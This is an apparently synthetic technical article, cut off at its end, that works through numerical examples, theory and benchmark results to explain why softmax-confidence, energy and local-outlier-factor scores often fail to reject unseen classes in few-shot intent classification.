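# Why softmax-confidence and density-based scores fail to reject unseen classes in few-shot text classification

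## The task, the scores and how rejection is measured

Open-set text classification means sorting texts into a fixed list of classes while declining to label any text that belongs to none of them. An ordinary classifier cannot decline, because it assigns every text a class from its list. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from news. Journalists began writing about COVID-19 only after December 2019, so a topic classifier trained earlier had to assign those articles to an older topic.

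In the few-shot version of the task, developers typically supply five, ten or twenty labelled examples per class. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas et al., 2020) argues that this is the usual commercial situation, since a team extending a dialogue system to a new subject starts with very little data.

Known classes have labelled training examples, and unseen classes have none. Much of the literature calls inputs from unseen classes "out-of-scope" or "out-of-distribution", though "out-of-distribution" is the broader term. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) describes open-set recognition as training on some of a dataset's classes and testing on all of them, whereas work on out-of-distribution detection often takes test inputs from a different dataset.

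A bank's chat assistant might handle four intents, or things a customer wants to do: report a lost card, link an existing card, ask about a reversed top-up, and ask about a failed top-up. A developer writes five sample queries for each. If a customer then types "what's the extended zipcode for my address", none of the four intents fits, and the assistant should reply that it cannot help with that. An assistant that cannot reject queries will choose one of the intents anyway and may start replacing a card that isn't lost. A question about exchange rates on card payments would be harder to reject because it comes from the same domain as the known intents and shares their vocabulary.

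### From a sentence to a decision

The query first goes through an encoder, a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text. Many of the older experiments use BERT, which learned by predicting missing words. The encoder turns each word or word fragment into a vector, and a common next step is to average these into one feature vector z for the whole sentence. Developers either adjust the encoder to the new task or leave it fixed and train only a small classifier on top.

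That classifier's last layer computes one number per known class, v = Wz + b, where the matrix W and the vector b come from training. These numbers are the logits. Softmax then converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

probability of class i = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_K)), for K known classes.

Suppose the zip-code question produces logits of 5, 3, 1 and 1 for the four banking intents. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, with a sum of 173.9, so the probabilities are 0.853, 0.115, 0.016 and 0.016. The classifier answers "lost card" with a probability of 85%. It has no fifth class for "none of these", so the four probabilities must add up to one whatever the customer typed.

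The rejection step reduces the logits to a single score. The most common choice is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is 0.853 here, and a low value is treated as a reason to reject. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed MSP, which has been the baseline ever since. The energy score instead uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is 5.16 in the example. Subtracting 4 from every logit lowers this logarithm to 1.16 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

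Other scores are computed from the feature vectors rather than the logits. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of training examples around a point with the density around its neighbours. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from the input's features to the nearest class mean, scaled by the estimated covariance of the features so that differences count for less in directions where the features vary a lot. For both scores, a high value is a reason to reject the input.

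The last step is to set a threshold. With an MSP threshold of 0.8, the assistant accepts the zip-code question and answers it wrongly, but with 0.9 it rejects the question. The threshold is hard to choose because, as Costache and colleagues point out, nobody can estimate the proportion of unseen-class inputs without prior knowledge of them.

### Three goals for one threshold

Papers that reject inputs by thresholding a score pursue at least three different goals, and results for one do not necessarily apply to another. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) presents these goals together as optimisation problems.

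In selective classification, every input belongs to a known class, and the system minimises the misclassified inputs it accepts, subject to a cap on the fraction of inputs it may reject. In unseen-class detection, it minimises the unseen-class inputs it accepts, subject to a cap on the fraction of known-class inputs it rejects. This second objective does not count wrong labels on accepted known-class inputs. The combined problem minimises a sum of both kinds of bad acceptance, weighted by how serious each is, and caps the fraction of all inputs rejected.

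| Input | Catching mistakes | Catching unseen classes | Catching both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, right label | accept | accept | accept |
| Known class, wrong label | reject | accept | reject |
| Unseen class | does not occur | reject | reject |

A score can get better at detecting unseen classes by treating misclassified known inputs as safer, even though anyone who wants correct answers needs those inputs rejected. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, observed this with an image classifier trained on 200 classes and tested against photographs from a nature collection. The energy score beat MSP at telling known from unseen images, but it did no better at separating unseen images from correctly labelled ones. Its gain came from misclassified known images, whose scores had moved closer to those of the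 correctly labelled ones. It was therefore worse than MSP at the combined problem of rejecting both misclassified and unseen images.

A bank would presumably want the combined problem solved, since a wrong answer annoys the customer whether or not the right intent was on the list. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, formulate this problem for text as open-set selective classification and count every prediction on an unseen-class input as an error. Weighting both kinds of error equally is a convention, and Xia and Bouganis instead let the practitioner set the relative weight.

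### Measuring rejection on ten inputs

Coverage is the fraction of all inputs that a system accepts and labels rather than rejects. Risk is the error rate among the accepted inputs, with every accepted unseen-class input counted as an error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the same two measures for classifiers that encounter only known classes, and plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes to give the risk-coverage curve.

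Suppose ten queries reach the assistant, eight from known classes and two from unseen ones. The classifier would label seven of the eight known-class queries correctly. The table lists the queries from highest to lowest MSP, and each row lowers the threshold just enough to accept one more query.

| Threshold | Newly accepted query | Coverage | Risk | Unseen accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | known, right label | 10% | 0% | 0 of 2 |
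| 0.96 | known, right label | 20% | 0% | 0 of 2 |
| 0.93 | unseen | 30% | 33% | 1 of 2 |
| 0.91 | known, right label | 40% | 25% | 1 of 2 |
| 0.86 | known, right label | 50% | 20% | 1 of 2 |
| 0.79 | known, right label | 60% | 17% | 1 of 2 |
| 0.70 | known, wrong label | 70% | 29% | 1 of 2 |
| 0.62 | known, right label | 80% | 25% | 1 of 2 |
| 0.48 | unseen | 90% | 33% | 2 of 2 |
| 0.41 | known, right label | 100% | 30% | 2 of 2 |

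Raising the threshold does not always reduce risk. Going from 0.79 to 0.93 halves coverage and doubles the risk, because the query from an unseen class that scored 0.93 is still accepted while correctly classified queries are rejected. To reject that query too, the bank has to reject 80% of its traffic.

The false acceptance rate is the fraction of unseen-class inputs that the system accepts. For the assistant, it is 50% at every threshold from 0.62 to 0.93. Recall on unseen inputs is the fraction that the system rejects, or one minus the false acceptance rate. A system can maximise recall by rejecting everything, so many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the fraction of rejected inputs that were unseen. At a threshold of 0.62, the assistant rejects two queries, one of them unseen, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. At 0.96, it rejects eight queries,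 including both unseen ones, so recall rises to 100%, precision falls to 25% and F1 falls to 40%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. For unseen classes, it equals the probability that a random unseen-class input is ranked as more rejectable than a random known-class input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The ten queries form 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one unseen-class and one known-class query. The unseen-class query at 0.93 scores below two known-class queries, and the one at 0.48 scores below seven, so nine of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 56%.

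The same ten scores give different AUROCs for the other goals. Error detection compares the one misclassified query with the seven correct ones, and five of the seven pairs are in order (71%). The combined problem groups the misclassified query with the unseen ones, and 13 of the 21 pairs are in order (62%). Hendrycks and Gimpel found similar differences in real text, and which AUROC was higher depended on the dataset. On newsgroup posts with five of twenty subjects held out of training, MSP had an AUROC of 89% for the classifier's errors and 75% for posts on the held-out subjects. On Reuters news stories with twelve of 52 subjects held out, its AUROC was 91% for errors and 95% for unseen subjects.

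Some of these measures also depend on how common unseen inputs are. If each of the two unseen queries arrives twice and the threshold stays at 0.62, the false acceptance rate and the AUROC do not change. Risk rises from 25% to 33%, since the assistant now accepts nine queries and gets three wrong. F1 on unseen inputs improves from 50% to 57% even though the customer is worse off, because a larger share of the rejected queries is now unseen. AUROC is stable, but it does not show how many bad answers will get through at the threshold a bank actually uses.

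### A ceiling that no score can exceed

Part of the risk in such a table is unavoidable at high coverage. Let a fraction p of all inputs come from unseen classes, and let the system accept a fraction c. The classifier can output only known classes, so its correct answers can make up at most 1 − p of all inputs. They also cannot outnumber the accepted inputs. The correct and accepted inputs are therefore at most the smaller of c and 1 − p, as fractions of the whole. Dividing by c gives

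accuracy at coverage c ≤ min(1, (1 − p)/c).

If two in ten queries come from unseen classes, p is 0.2. The highest possible accuracy is then 100% at coverage up to 80%, 89% at 90% coverage, and 80% at full coverage.

The formula is a special case of a bound that Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. If a classifier labels a fraction a of all inputs correctly when it rejects nothing, its accuracy at coverage c cannot exceed min(1, a/c). With unseen classes present, a is at most 1 − p, and lower if the classifier also mislabels inputs from known classes. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) derives the bound and notes that a score attains it if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

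For the ten queries, a is 0.7, so the best possible accuracy at 80% coverage is 87.5%. The MSP scores in the table reach 75%. The 12.5-point gap is entirely due to the order of the scores, because an unseen query ranks near the top and a correct answer ranks last. Any rescaling that preserves this order changes the threshold needed for a given coverage but does not change the gap.

### The benchmarks and their held-out classes

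Three collections of short English texts recur in this literature. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) still includes two of them, BANKING77 and CLINC150, among its seven test sets.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Training / validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | assistant queries from 10 domains | 150 | 15,000 / 3,000 / 4,500, plus 1,200 out-of-scope |
| BANKING77 | bank customer queries | 77 | 9,003 / 1,000 / 3,080 |
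| StackOverflow | titles of technical questions | 20 | 12,000 / 2,000 / 6,000 |

CLINC150 is the only one of the three with purpose-made unseen inputs. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, paid crowd workers to write queries for an assistant. The zip-code question above, for example, fits none of the 150 intents. Some of the out-of-scope queries were mistakes that workers made when writing for a particular intent. Others were written in response to prompts on topics found on Quora and Wikipedia, but only about 69% of the queries from those prompts were out of scope, so they had to be checked.

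Larson and colleagues report recall on out-of-scope queries because they consider false acceptance the worse error. It gives the user a completely wrong response, whereas a needless rejection only prompts the user to try again. In their 2019 experiments, high accuracy on known classes did not ensure good rejection, even with far more than a few examples per class. A BERT classifier trained on 100 queries per intent labelled 96.2% of in-scope queries correctly, but with a threshold on its probabilities it caught 52.3% of out-of-scope queries.

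The size of the unseen set varies between papers. Larson and colleagues kept 1,000 out-of-scope queries for testing. These make up 18.2% of the 5,500 test queries, so accuracy at full coverage, where no query is rejected, cannot exceed 81.8%. *Open World Classification with Adaptive Negative Samples* (2023) uses all 1,200 out-of-scope queries for testing, which increases the test set to 5,700 and lowers the maximum to 78.9%. *A Clustering Framework for Unsupervised and Semi-supervised New Intent Discovery* (2023) leaves out the out-of-scope queries.

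BANKING77 has no out-of-scope queries. Its 77 intents all concern one bank's services, and some overlap, such as failed and reversed top-ups. With ten training examples per intent, the best model that Casanueva and colleagues tested labelled 85.2% of the test queries correctly, compared with 93.4% with the full training set. These accuracies don't measure rejection, because every test query belonged to a class the model had trained on. The StackOverflow set, which has 1,000 question titles in each of 20 classes, has no out-of-scope questions either.

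Researchers simulate unseen classes by holding out some of a dataset's classes. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) treats 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes as known. It removes the rest from the training data and, at test time, merges them into a single "open" class that the system should reject. It averages the results over ten runs.

The share of classes treated as known largely determines p, and therefore the ceiling on accuracy at full coverage. BANKING77 has 40 test queries per intent. At a 25% share, 19 intents are known, which gives 760 known-class queries and 2,320 unseen ones. The ceiling is then 24.7%, and any system that accepts more than about a quarter of the queries must make errors. At a 75% share, 58 intents are known and the ceiling is 75.3%. Risk figures from the two settings are therefore hardly comparable, and there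 is no particular reason to think either proportion resembles the queries a bank receives.

Averages over classes also need careful reading. Zhang and colleagues report a macro F1, which gives every class equal weight and counts the merged open class as a single class. At the 75% share on BANKING77, MSP with a threshold of 0.5 had a macro F1 of 83.6% but an F1 of 39.2% on the open class. The open-class score has little effect on the macro F1 because it is one of 59 scores averaged.

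Held-out classes also differ from the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150. Larson and colleagues object that held-out classes form a few coherent groups, while real users' out-of-scope queries vary widely. The objection is fair, but the held-out classes in BANKING77 are close to the known ones, so they test the case of the customer who asks about exchange rates.

For the few-shot version, *APP* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) kept 5, 10 or 20 training examples for each known class of BANKING77 and StackOverflow, also shrank the validation set, and left the test set at full size. With five examples for each of 19 banking intents, a classifier has 95 labelled sentences to learn from and 3,080 queries to accept or reject.

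## Maximum softmax probability: failure even with perfect probabilities

The cheapest way to decide which of those queries to reject is the MSP rule of Hendrycks and Gimpel, with a fixed threshold t:

accept x if maxᵢ pᵢ(x) ≥ t, and reject it otherwise.

The rule requires no extra training and no examples of unseen classes. The 2016 paper that introduced it tested it on text models that are tiny by current standards, such as a linear classifier on 30-dimensional word vectors. Besides posts and news stories on held-out subjects, the tests included texts from other sources. With a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, MSP had an AUROC of 95% for telling those reviews from customer reviews of products. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal, the AUROC was 80% for words in tweets but only 61% for words in weblogs, which read more like newspaper prose. All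 these figures compare unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones that the model labelled correctly. Misclassified familiar inputs also tend to score low, so including them would probably reduce the figures a little.

MSP ranked inputs much better than it estimated the classifier's chance of being right. The average MSP was 93% on the weblog words and 91% on random noise fed into a classifier of handwritten digits, yet MSP still separated the noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

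Narasimhan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the classifier's probabilities are exactly right and maximum softmax probability (MSP) still rejects the wrong inputs. A classifier with better probability estimates therefore would not necessarily solve the problem.

### The best possible rule

Their analysis starts from the rule that someone with complete knowledge would use. Let P_in(x) be the probability density of input x among known-class inputs, and P_out(x) its density among unseen-class inputs. Rejecting a known-class input costs c_in, accepting an unseen-class input costs c_out, and accepting a known-class input with the wrong label costs 1 − c_in − c_out. For a given x, the two options then have these expected costs:

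reject: c_in · P_in(x)

accept with label y: (1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(x) · (1 − P_in(y|x)) + c_out · P_out(x)

The best label is the most probable known class. Dividing both costs by P_in(x) gives the optimal rule, which is to reject x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max P_in(y|x)) + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in.

The first term contains the MSP of a perfect classifier. The second contains a density ratio, which is large when x is much more typical of unseen classes than of known ones.

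Suppose c_in is 0.2 and c_out is 0.3, which leaves 0.5 for a wrong label. An input with an MSP of 0.95 and a density ratio of 1 gets 0.025 + 0.3 = 0.325, so the system should reject it. An input with an MSP of 0.70 and a density ratio of 0.1 gets 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18, so the system should accept it. Any threshold on MSP alone that accepts the second input also accepts the first.

If c_out is zero, the density ratio drops out and the rule becomes a fixed threshold on MSP. MSP is therefore the best possible score for catching mistakes when every input belongs to a known class, provided the probabilities are right. If c_in and c_out add up to one, wrong labels carry no penalty and MSP drops out instead. A bank that wants to avoid both mislabeling inputs from known classes and accepting inputs from unseen ones needs both terms. Estimating the density ratio requires either evidence about unseen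 inputs, such as the extra texts used in outlier exposure, or an assumption about them.

### How the unseen class's share disappears

MSP could still work if it happened to rise and fall with the density ratio. In the open-set setting, the known-class inputs are all the inputs with the unseen class removed. That removal causes the problem, even though such a simple relationship between the two sets looks favourable.

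Call the unseen class u and let P(i|x) be the true probability of class i among all inputs, including those from u. A classifier that trains only on known classes, with unlimited data and no errors of estimation, learns

P_in(i|x) = P(i|x) / (1 − P(u|x)).

If 100 copies of an ambiguous text include eight from class 1, two from class 2 and 90 from the unseen class, the training set contains only the ten from classes 1 and 2. Eight of those ten belong to class 1, so the correct probability for the classifier to learn is 0.80. If the copies of another text split 50, 45 and five, in the same order, the training set contains 95 of them, and the correct probability of class 1 is 50/95, or 0.53. The table adds a third text, which clearly belongs to class 1.

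| Input | True probability of class 1 | Class 2 | Unseen class | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

MSP ranks A above B, although A almost certainly comes from the unseen class and B almost certainly doesn't. Any threshold that rejects A also rejects B. The order is wrong for the combined problem too, because the label on A will be wrong 92% of the time and the label on B will be wrong half the time.

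Narasimhan and colleagues work out the optimal rule for this setting when wrong labels on known-class inputs cost nothing. The system should reject x when P(u|x) exceeds a constant t*, given by

t*/(1 − t*) = c_in · P(u) / (c_out · (1 − P(u))),

where P(u) is the unseen class's share of all inputs. If every wrong decision to accept or reject costs the same, t* is 0.5, and the system should reject whatever more probably belongs to the unseen class.

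The same rule can be written in terms of MSP. P(u|x) exceeds t* exactly when 1 − P(u|x) is below 1 − t*. Dividing the largest true probability of a known class by each of these turns the condition into

MSP > max P(i|x) / (1 − t*), with the maximum taken over known classes.

So the optimal rule rejects inputs whose MSP is too high, the opposite of the usual practice. This does not justify reversing the usual rule, because the threshold on the right differs from input to input. With t* at 0.5, it is 0.16 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.80 for C. Only A exceeds its threshold and should be rejected, but a reversed rule with one fixed threshold would reject C before A. Since A's MSP lies between those of B and C, no fixed threshold can separate A from the other two, whether it rejects high or low values. The correct thresholds also depend on the true probabilities before the unseen class was removed,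 which the classifier cannot supply.

In an even simpler example, all known classes are equally likely. With four banking intents, the MSP is then 0.25, whether the unseen class has a probability of 5% or 95%. At a threshold of 0.2, MSP accepts all such inputs, and at 0.3 it rejects them all. For any fixed threshold, Narasimhan and colleagues can therefore construct a distribution of inputs on which MSP gets every decision wrong. They make the unseen class nearly certain if the threshold is at most 0.25, and nearly impossible if it is higher.

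In a less artificial case, one of their simulations, four classes are round Gaussian clouds of points, and the classifier trains on three of them. Points from the fourth cloud get a higher MSP than points from the known clouds. This can happen whenever an unseen class lies beyond one known class, on the side away from the others. In the bank's case, a question about ordering a spare card might resemble "lost card" a little and the other three intents hardly at all. Softmax would then give "lost card" a high probability. The largest logit also fails in this simulation, and the gap between the two largest probabilities can fail for the same reason.

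Some text classifiers replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-World Classification* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2018) favours this design because softmax normalises over the known classes, whereas separate outputs can all be low at once. This gives a real network more freedom, but the counterexample still applies because the training examples for "not class 1" come only from the other known classes. For input A, eight of the ten remaining copies belong to class 1, so the correct yes-or-no output for class 1 is again 0.80.

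This failure does not depend on having few examples. A thousand examples per intent would bring the classifier's output for input A closer to the correct 0.80, but 0.80 is itself misleading. However, the result does not show how often real unseen classes behave like A.

### Why a few examples produce large logits

Real classifiers also give incorrect probabilities, and few-shot training encourages overconfident ones. With two known classes, logits of (2, 0) give a maximum softmax probability of 0.88. Multiplying the logits by three raises it to 0.998 without changing the predicted class.

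Training usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For a correctly classified example, the loss is 0.127 with logits (2, 0) and 0.0025 with logits (6, 0), so the optimiser can reduce the loss by making the logits larger. A training example on the wrong side of the boundary normally stops this, because its loss increases as the logits grow. Suppose a classifier gets ten examples right and one wrong, all with the same gap between the two logits. The total loss is 3.40 at a gap of 2 and 6.03 at a gap of 6. It is lowest at a gap of 2.3, where the classifier's confidence is 91%, the same as its accuracy of ten in eleven. Without the error, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

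A few-shot classifier is very likely to be in this second situation. Five examples for each of 19 intents make 95 sentences, and the standard version of BERT represents each as a vector of 768 numbers. These vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent, and if they are, a linear layer can fit any labels, even random ones.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent on a linear classifier drives the loss to zero and the length of the weight vector to infinity. The direction of the weights converges to that of the boundary with the widest margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, still presents this as the standard result and contrasts it with linear regression, where exact solutions of finite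 size exist.

The length grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 100 steps to 10,000 roughly doubles it. The proof assumes no penalty on large weights and no early stopping, and it covers deep networks only in a restricted setting. The size of the logits in a particular few-shot classifier therefore depends on how its developer trained it. Still, with so few examples, the data doesn't limit their size.

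Larger weights also enlarge the logits of unseen inputs, which pass through the same layer. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) measured the logits of an image classifier as it trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The average length of the logit vector kept increasing during training, both for the known classes and for unseen photographs of house numbers. In one example, a known image and an unseen image both had an MSP of 1.0. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so logits can grow this way even without a shortage of examples.

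How much this harms rejection depends on whether the order of the scores changes. With two known classes, multiplying all logits by the same number preserves the order, so only the threshold has to change. With three classes, the order can change. Logits of (1, 0, −9) give an MSP of 0.73 and (1.5, 0, 0) give 0.69, but multiplying the logits by three changes these to 0.95 and 0.98, which reverses the order. Very large logits also cause ties. In single-precision arithmetic, a gap of 18 between two logits rounds to a probability of exactly one, and no threshold can separate inputs that all score one.

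Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant after training, so it can reverse only the uniform part of the growth. Wei and colleagues instead divided each logit vector by its own length during training, so that the network could reduce its loss only by changing the vector's direction. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images, the false acceptance rate fell from 49.5% to 15.7%, averaged over six sets of unseen images. When the known classes were the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it fell only from 79.8% to 58.5%.

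### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common family of classifiers, ReLU networks, becomes more confident as inputs become stranger. A ReLU network sets negative intermediate values to zero, and its other steps are linear. It therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

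A straight line away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the fastest-growing logits tie, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the MSP approaches one. With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.2 per unit of distance, the MSP is 0.88 at distance 10 and 0.998 at distance 30. This happens in almost every direction, and a temperature only changes the distance at which the MSP gets close to one. But Hein and colleagues also show that when the logits are instead sums of bumps centred on the training examples, the probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

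The theorem requires inputs that can be arbitrarily large, and the paper that proves it notes that images do not qualify, since pixel values have a fixed range. A typical text classifier doesn't qualify either, because BERT's layers are not piecewise linear and a normalisation step keeps its feature vectors within a limited range. The linear layer on top behaves as the theorem describes, but only within that range. For a bank's assistant, the theorem is mainly a reason not to assume that a very strange query will get a low MSP.

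### The energy score as a reply

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) proposed the energy score to keep the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. The paper defines energy with a minus sign, so high energy is a reason to reject an input. The zip-code example omits the minus sign, so low values are a reason to reject. With that convention, the score is 2.13 for logits of (2, 0) and 12.13 for logits of (12, 10), although MSP is the same for both.

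The two scores are closely related:

log MSP = largest logit − energy score.

For the zip-code question, this is 5 − 5.16 = −0.16, the logarithm of 0.85. Liu and colleagues observe that both terms on the right tend to be larger for known-class inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference that would help separate known from unseen classes. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

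Across six sets of unseen images, the energy score reduced the average false acceptance rate from 51.0% to 33.0% at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and MSP had the higher AUROC on two of the six sets. Much of the gain was therefore at thresholds that accept nearly all known inputs.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) found a larger improvement on text in *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning*. They trained a recurrent network, a type that predates BERT, on the 150 intents of CLINC150.

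| Training queries per intent | Score | F1 on out-of-scope queries | Accuracy on in-scope queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | MSP | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| 100 | energy | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| 50 | MSP | 36.6% | 85.0% |
| 50 | energy | 66.5% | 86.4% |

Accuracy on in-scope queries also rose, so the energy score was not just rejecting more of everything. MSP's performance also fell more than the energy score's when the number of training queries was halved. But 50 queries per intent is far more than five or ten, and the network is old.

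The energy score has a weakness of its own, because ordinary training does not determine it. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) points out that adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes the energy score but not the cross-entropy loss. In the earlier example, a perfect classifier must give input A two logits that differ by 1.39 and input B two that differ by 0.11. But it can add any number to each pair, so A's energy score may be higher or lower than B's.

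Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless raises the score for known inputs, because it raises the logit of the correct class. But training also lowers the other logits, and the gradients on each example's logits sum to zero, so the loss never acts directly on their average. Known inputs usually get higher scores, but this is a side effect of how features and weights develop, and the loss does not guarantee it.

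MSP and the energy score also rank ambiguous inputs differently. With three known classes, logits of (3, 3, −6) give an MSP of 0.50 and an energy score of 3.69, while (2, −1, −1) give 0.91 and 2.10. The energy score is higher for the first input, which fits two known classes equally well, and MSP is higher for the second. Accepting the first input may be right if the aim is only to detect unseen classes, but a bank's classifier would then have to choose between two intents at random.

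Even if the energy score measured exactly how common an input is among known-class inputs, the optimal rule would need P_out(x) as well as P_in(x). Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with known inputs drawn from a normal distribution centred at 0 and unseen inputs drawn from one of the same width centred at 2. A perfect model of the known inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, although unseen inputs are hardly ever near −2. Its AUROC is 86%. A score that rejects the largest values reaches 92%, but choosing it requires knowing which side the unseen inputs lie on.

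Li and colleagues also tested scores based on logits, including MSP and energy, on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which it was 96.3% accurate. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the model accepted more than 95% of inputs from the SNLI dataset and more than 92% from QNLI. The SNLI result is weak evidence about unseen classes, because SNLI uses the same three labels and a good classifier ought to handle it. QNLI is a fairer test because its task is different, pairing questions with sentences that may or may not contain the answer, yet the model accepted its inputs almost as often as familiar ones.

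### Why MSP often works anyway

Despite these objections, MSP has been hard to beat. Li and colleagues consider the whole approach misconceived but still describe it as highly competitive on current benchmarks. Narasimhan and colleagues found mixed results when they compared MSP with energy. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, and counted accepting an unseen image three times as much as a wrong label. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, energy beat MSP on all five sets of unseen images. On house numbers, for example, energy scored 0.285 and MSP scored 0.318. With a larger model trained on ImageNet, MSP beat energy on seven of eight sets.

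They also built a score from their own optimal rule by adding an estimate of the density ratio to MSP. On the house numbers this reduced the area to 0.204. But when they trained on 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 60 as unseen classes, MSP did better, with an area of 0.262 compared with 0.290 and 0.309 for two versions of the new score. This is the experiment closest to the open-set setting of the counterexample. They acknowledge that their method is only as good as its estimate of the density ratio, and a bad estimate can evidently make the score worse than MSP alone.

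MSP can work because training pushes examples of each known class away from the boundaries between classes, along the features that distinguish those classes. A text on an unrelated subject often has few of these features, or has features of several classes at once, so its logits are closer together and its MSP is lower. The zip-code question, at 0.85, may score well below most genuine reports of lost cards. In terms of the counterexample, MSP works when unseen inputs fall between the known classes and fails when they fall beyond one of them. Growing logits push most scores towards one but don't necessarily change their order, so MSP can still rank unseen inputs below known ones. However, a threshold such as 0.5 becomes nearly useless because hardly any input scores below it.

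MSP is also the right score for catching a classifier's mistakes on known classes, which matters more when examples are scarce because few-shot classifiers make many such mistakes. If only a few of a bank's queries are out of scope, wrong labels on known intents could easily outnumber unseen-intent queries that the classifier fails to reject.

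## Local outlier factor: a density score that needs many neighbours

MSP and the energy score depend only on the logits, which can be large and well separated even when no training example is near the input. The local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares the density of training examples around the input with the density around its neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed the score in *LOF* (2000) for finding unusual records in databases. In text classification, LOF decides only whether to accept an input, and the ordinary classifier then labels the accepted inputs.

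### From distances to a ratio

The main setting is k, the number of neighbours used to compute the score. Suppose each text has a single feature and a known class has five training examples, with values 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. With k = 2, computing the score of a query at 10.5 takes four steps.

The first step is to find each training example's k-distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The two nearest neighbours of the example at 8 are at 7 and 9, both one unit away, so its k-distance is 1. The example at 9 is at the edge, and its two nearest neighbours are at 8 and 7, so its k-distance is 2.

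Next comes the reachability distance from a point p to each of its k nearest neighbours o:

reach(p, o) = max(k-distance of o, distance from p to o).

The query's neighbours are 9 and 8. The distance to 9 is 1.5, but 9 has a k-distance of 2, so the reachability distance is 2. For 8, the reachability distance is the actual distance, 2.5. Taking the larger of the actual distance and the k-distance stops very short distances, which vary a lot by chance, from dominating the result.

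The local density of a point is one divided by its average reachability distance. The query's average is 2.25, so its density is 0.44. The example at 9 has a reachability distance of 1 to the example at 8 and 2 to the example at 7. The example at 8 has a reachability distance of 1 to the example at 7 and 2 to the example at 9. Both examples average 1.5, so each has a density of 0.67.

LOF is then the average density of the neighbours divided by the point's own density:

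LOF = 0.67 / 0.44 = 1.5.

In this calculation, the query never counts as a neighbour of a training example. The documentation for *LocalOutlierFactor* in the Python library scikit-learn describes the same convention for scoring new data.

The final division lets tight and loose classes share one threshold. If the examples were at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 and the query at 105, every distance would be ten times as large, but the score would still be 1.5. Breunig and colleagues show why a single distance cut-off can fail, using a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100 and a stray point just outside the tight one. If the points in the loose cluster are further apart than the stray point is from the tight cluster, any cut-off that flags the stray point also flags the loose cluster. A bank may well have both tight and loose classes, since customers might report lost cards in much the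 same words but describe failed top-ups in many different ways.

Breunig and colleagues also prove that points deep inside an evenly spread cluster score close to 1, however dense the cluster is. Costache and colleagues therefore describe outlier factors as a way to avoid estimating a confidence threshold. A system still needs a cut-off above 1, which scikit-learn sets to 1.5 by default.

### Intent detection with full training sets

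Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, applied LOF to the features of a recurrent intent classifier that reads each sentence in both directions. LOF works best when classes are compact, but ordinary cross-entropy loss is already small once an example is on the right side of the boundary, even if its class is widely spread. Lin and Xu therefore also changed how the network trains.

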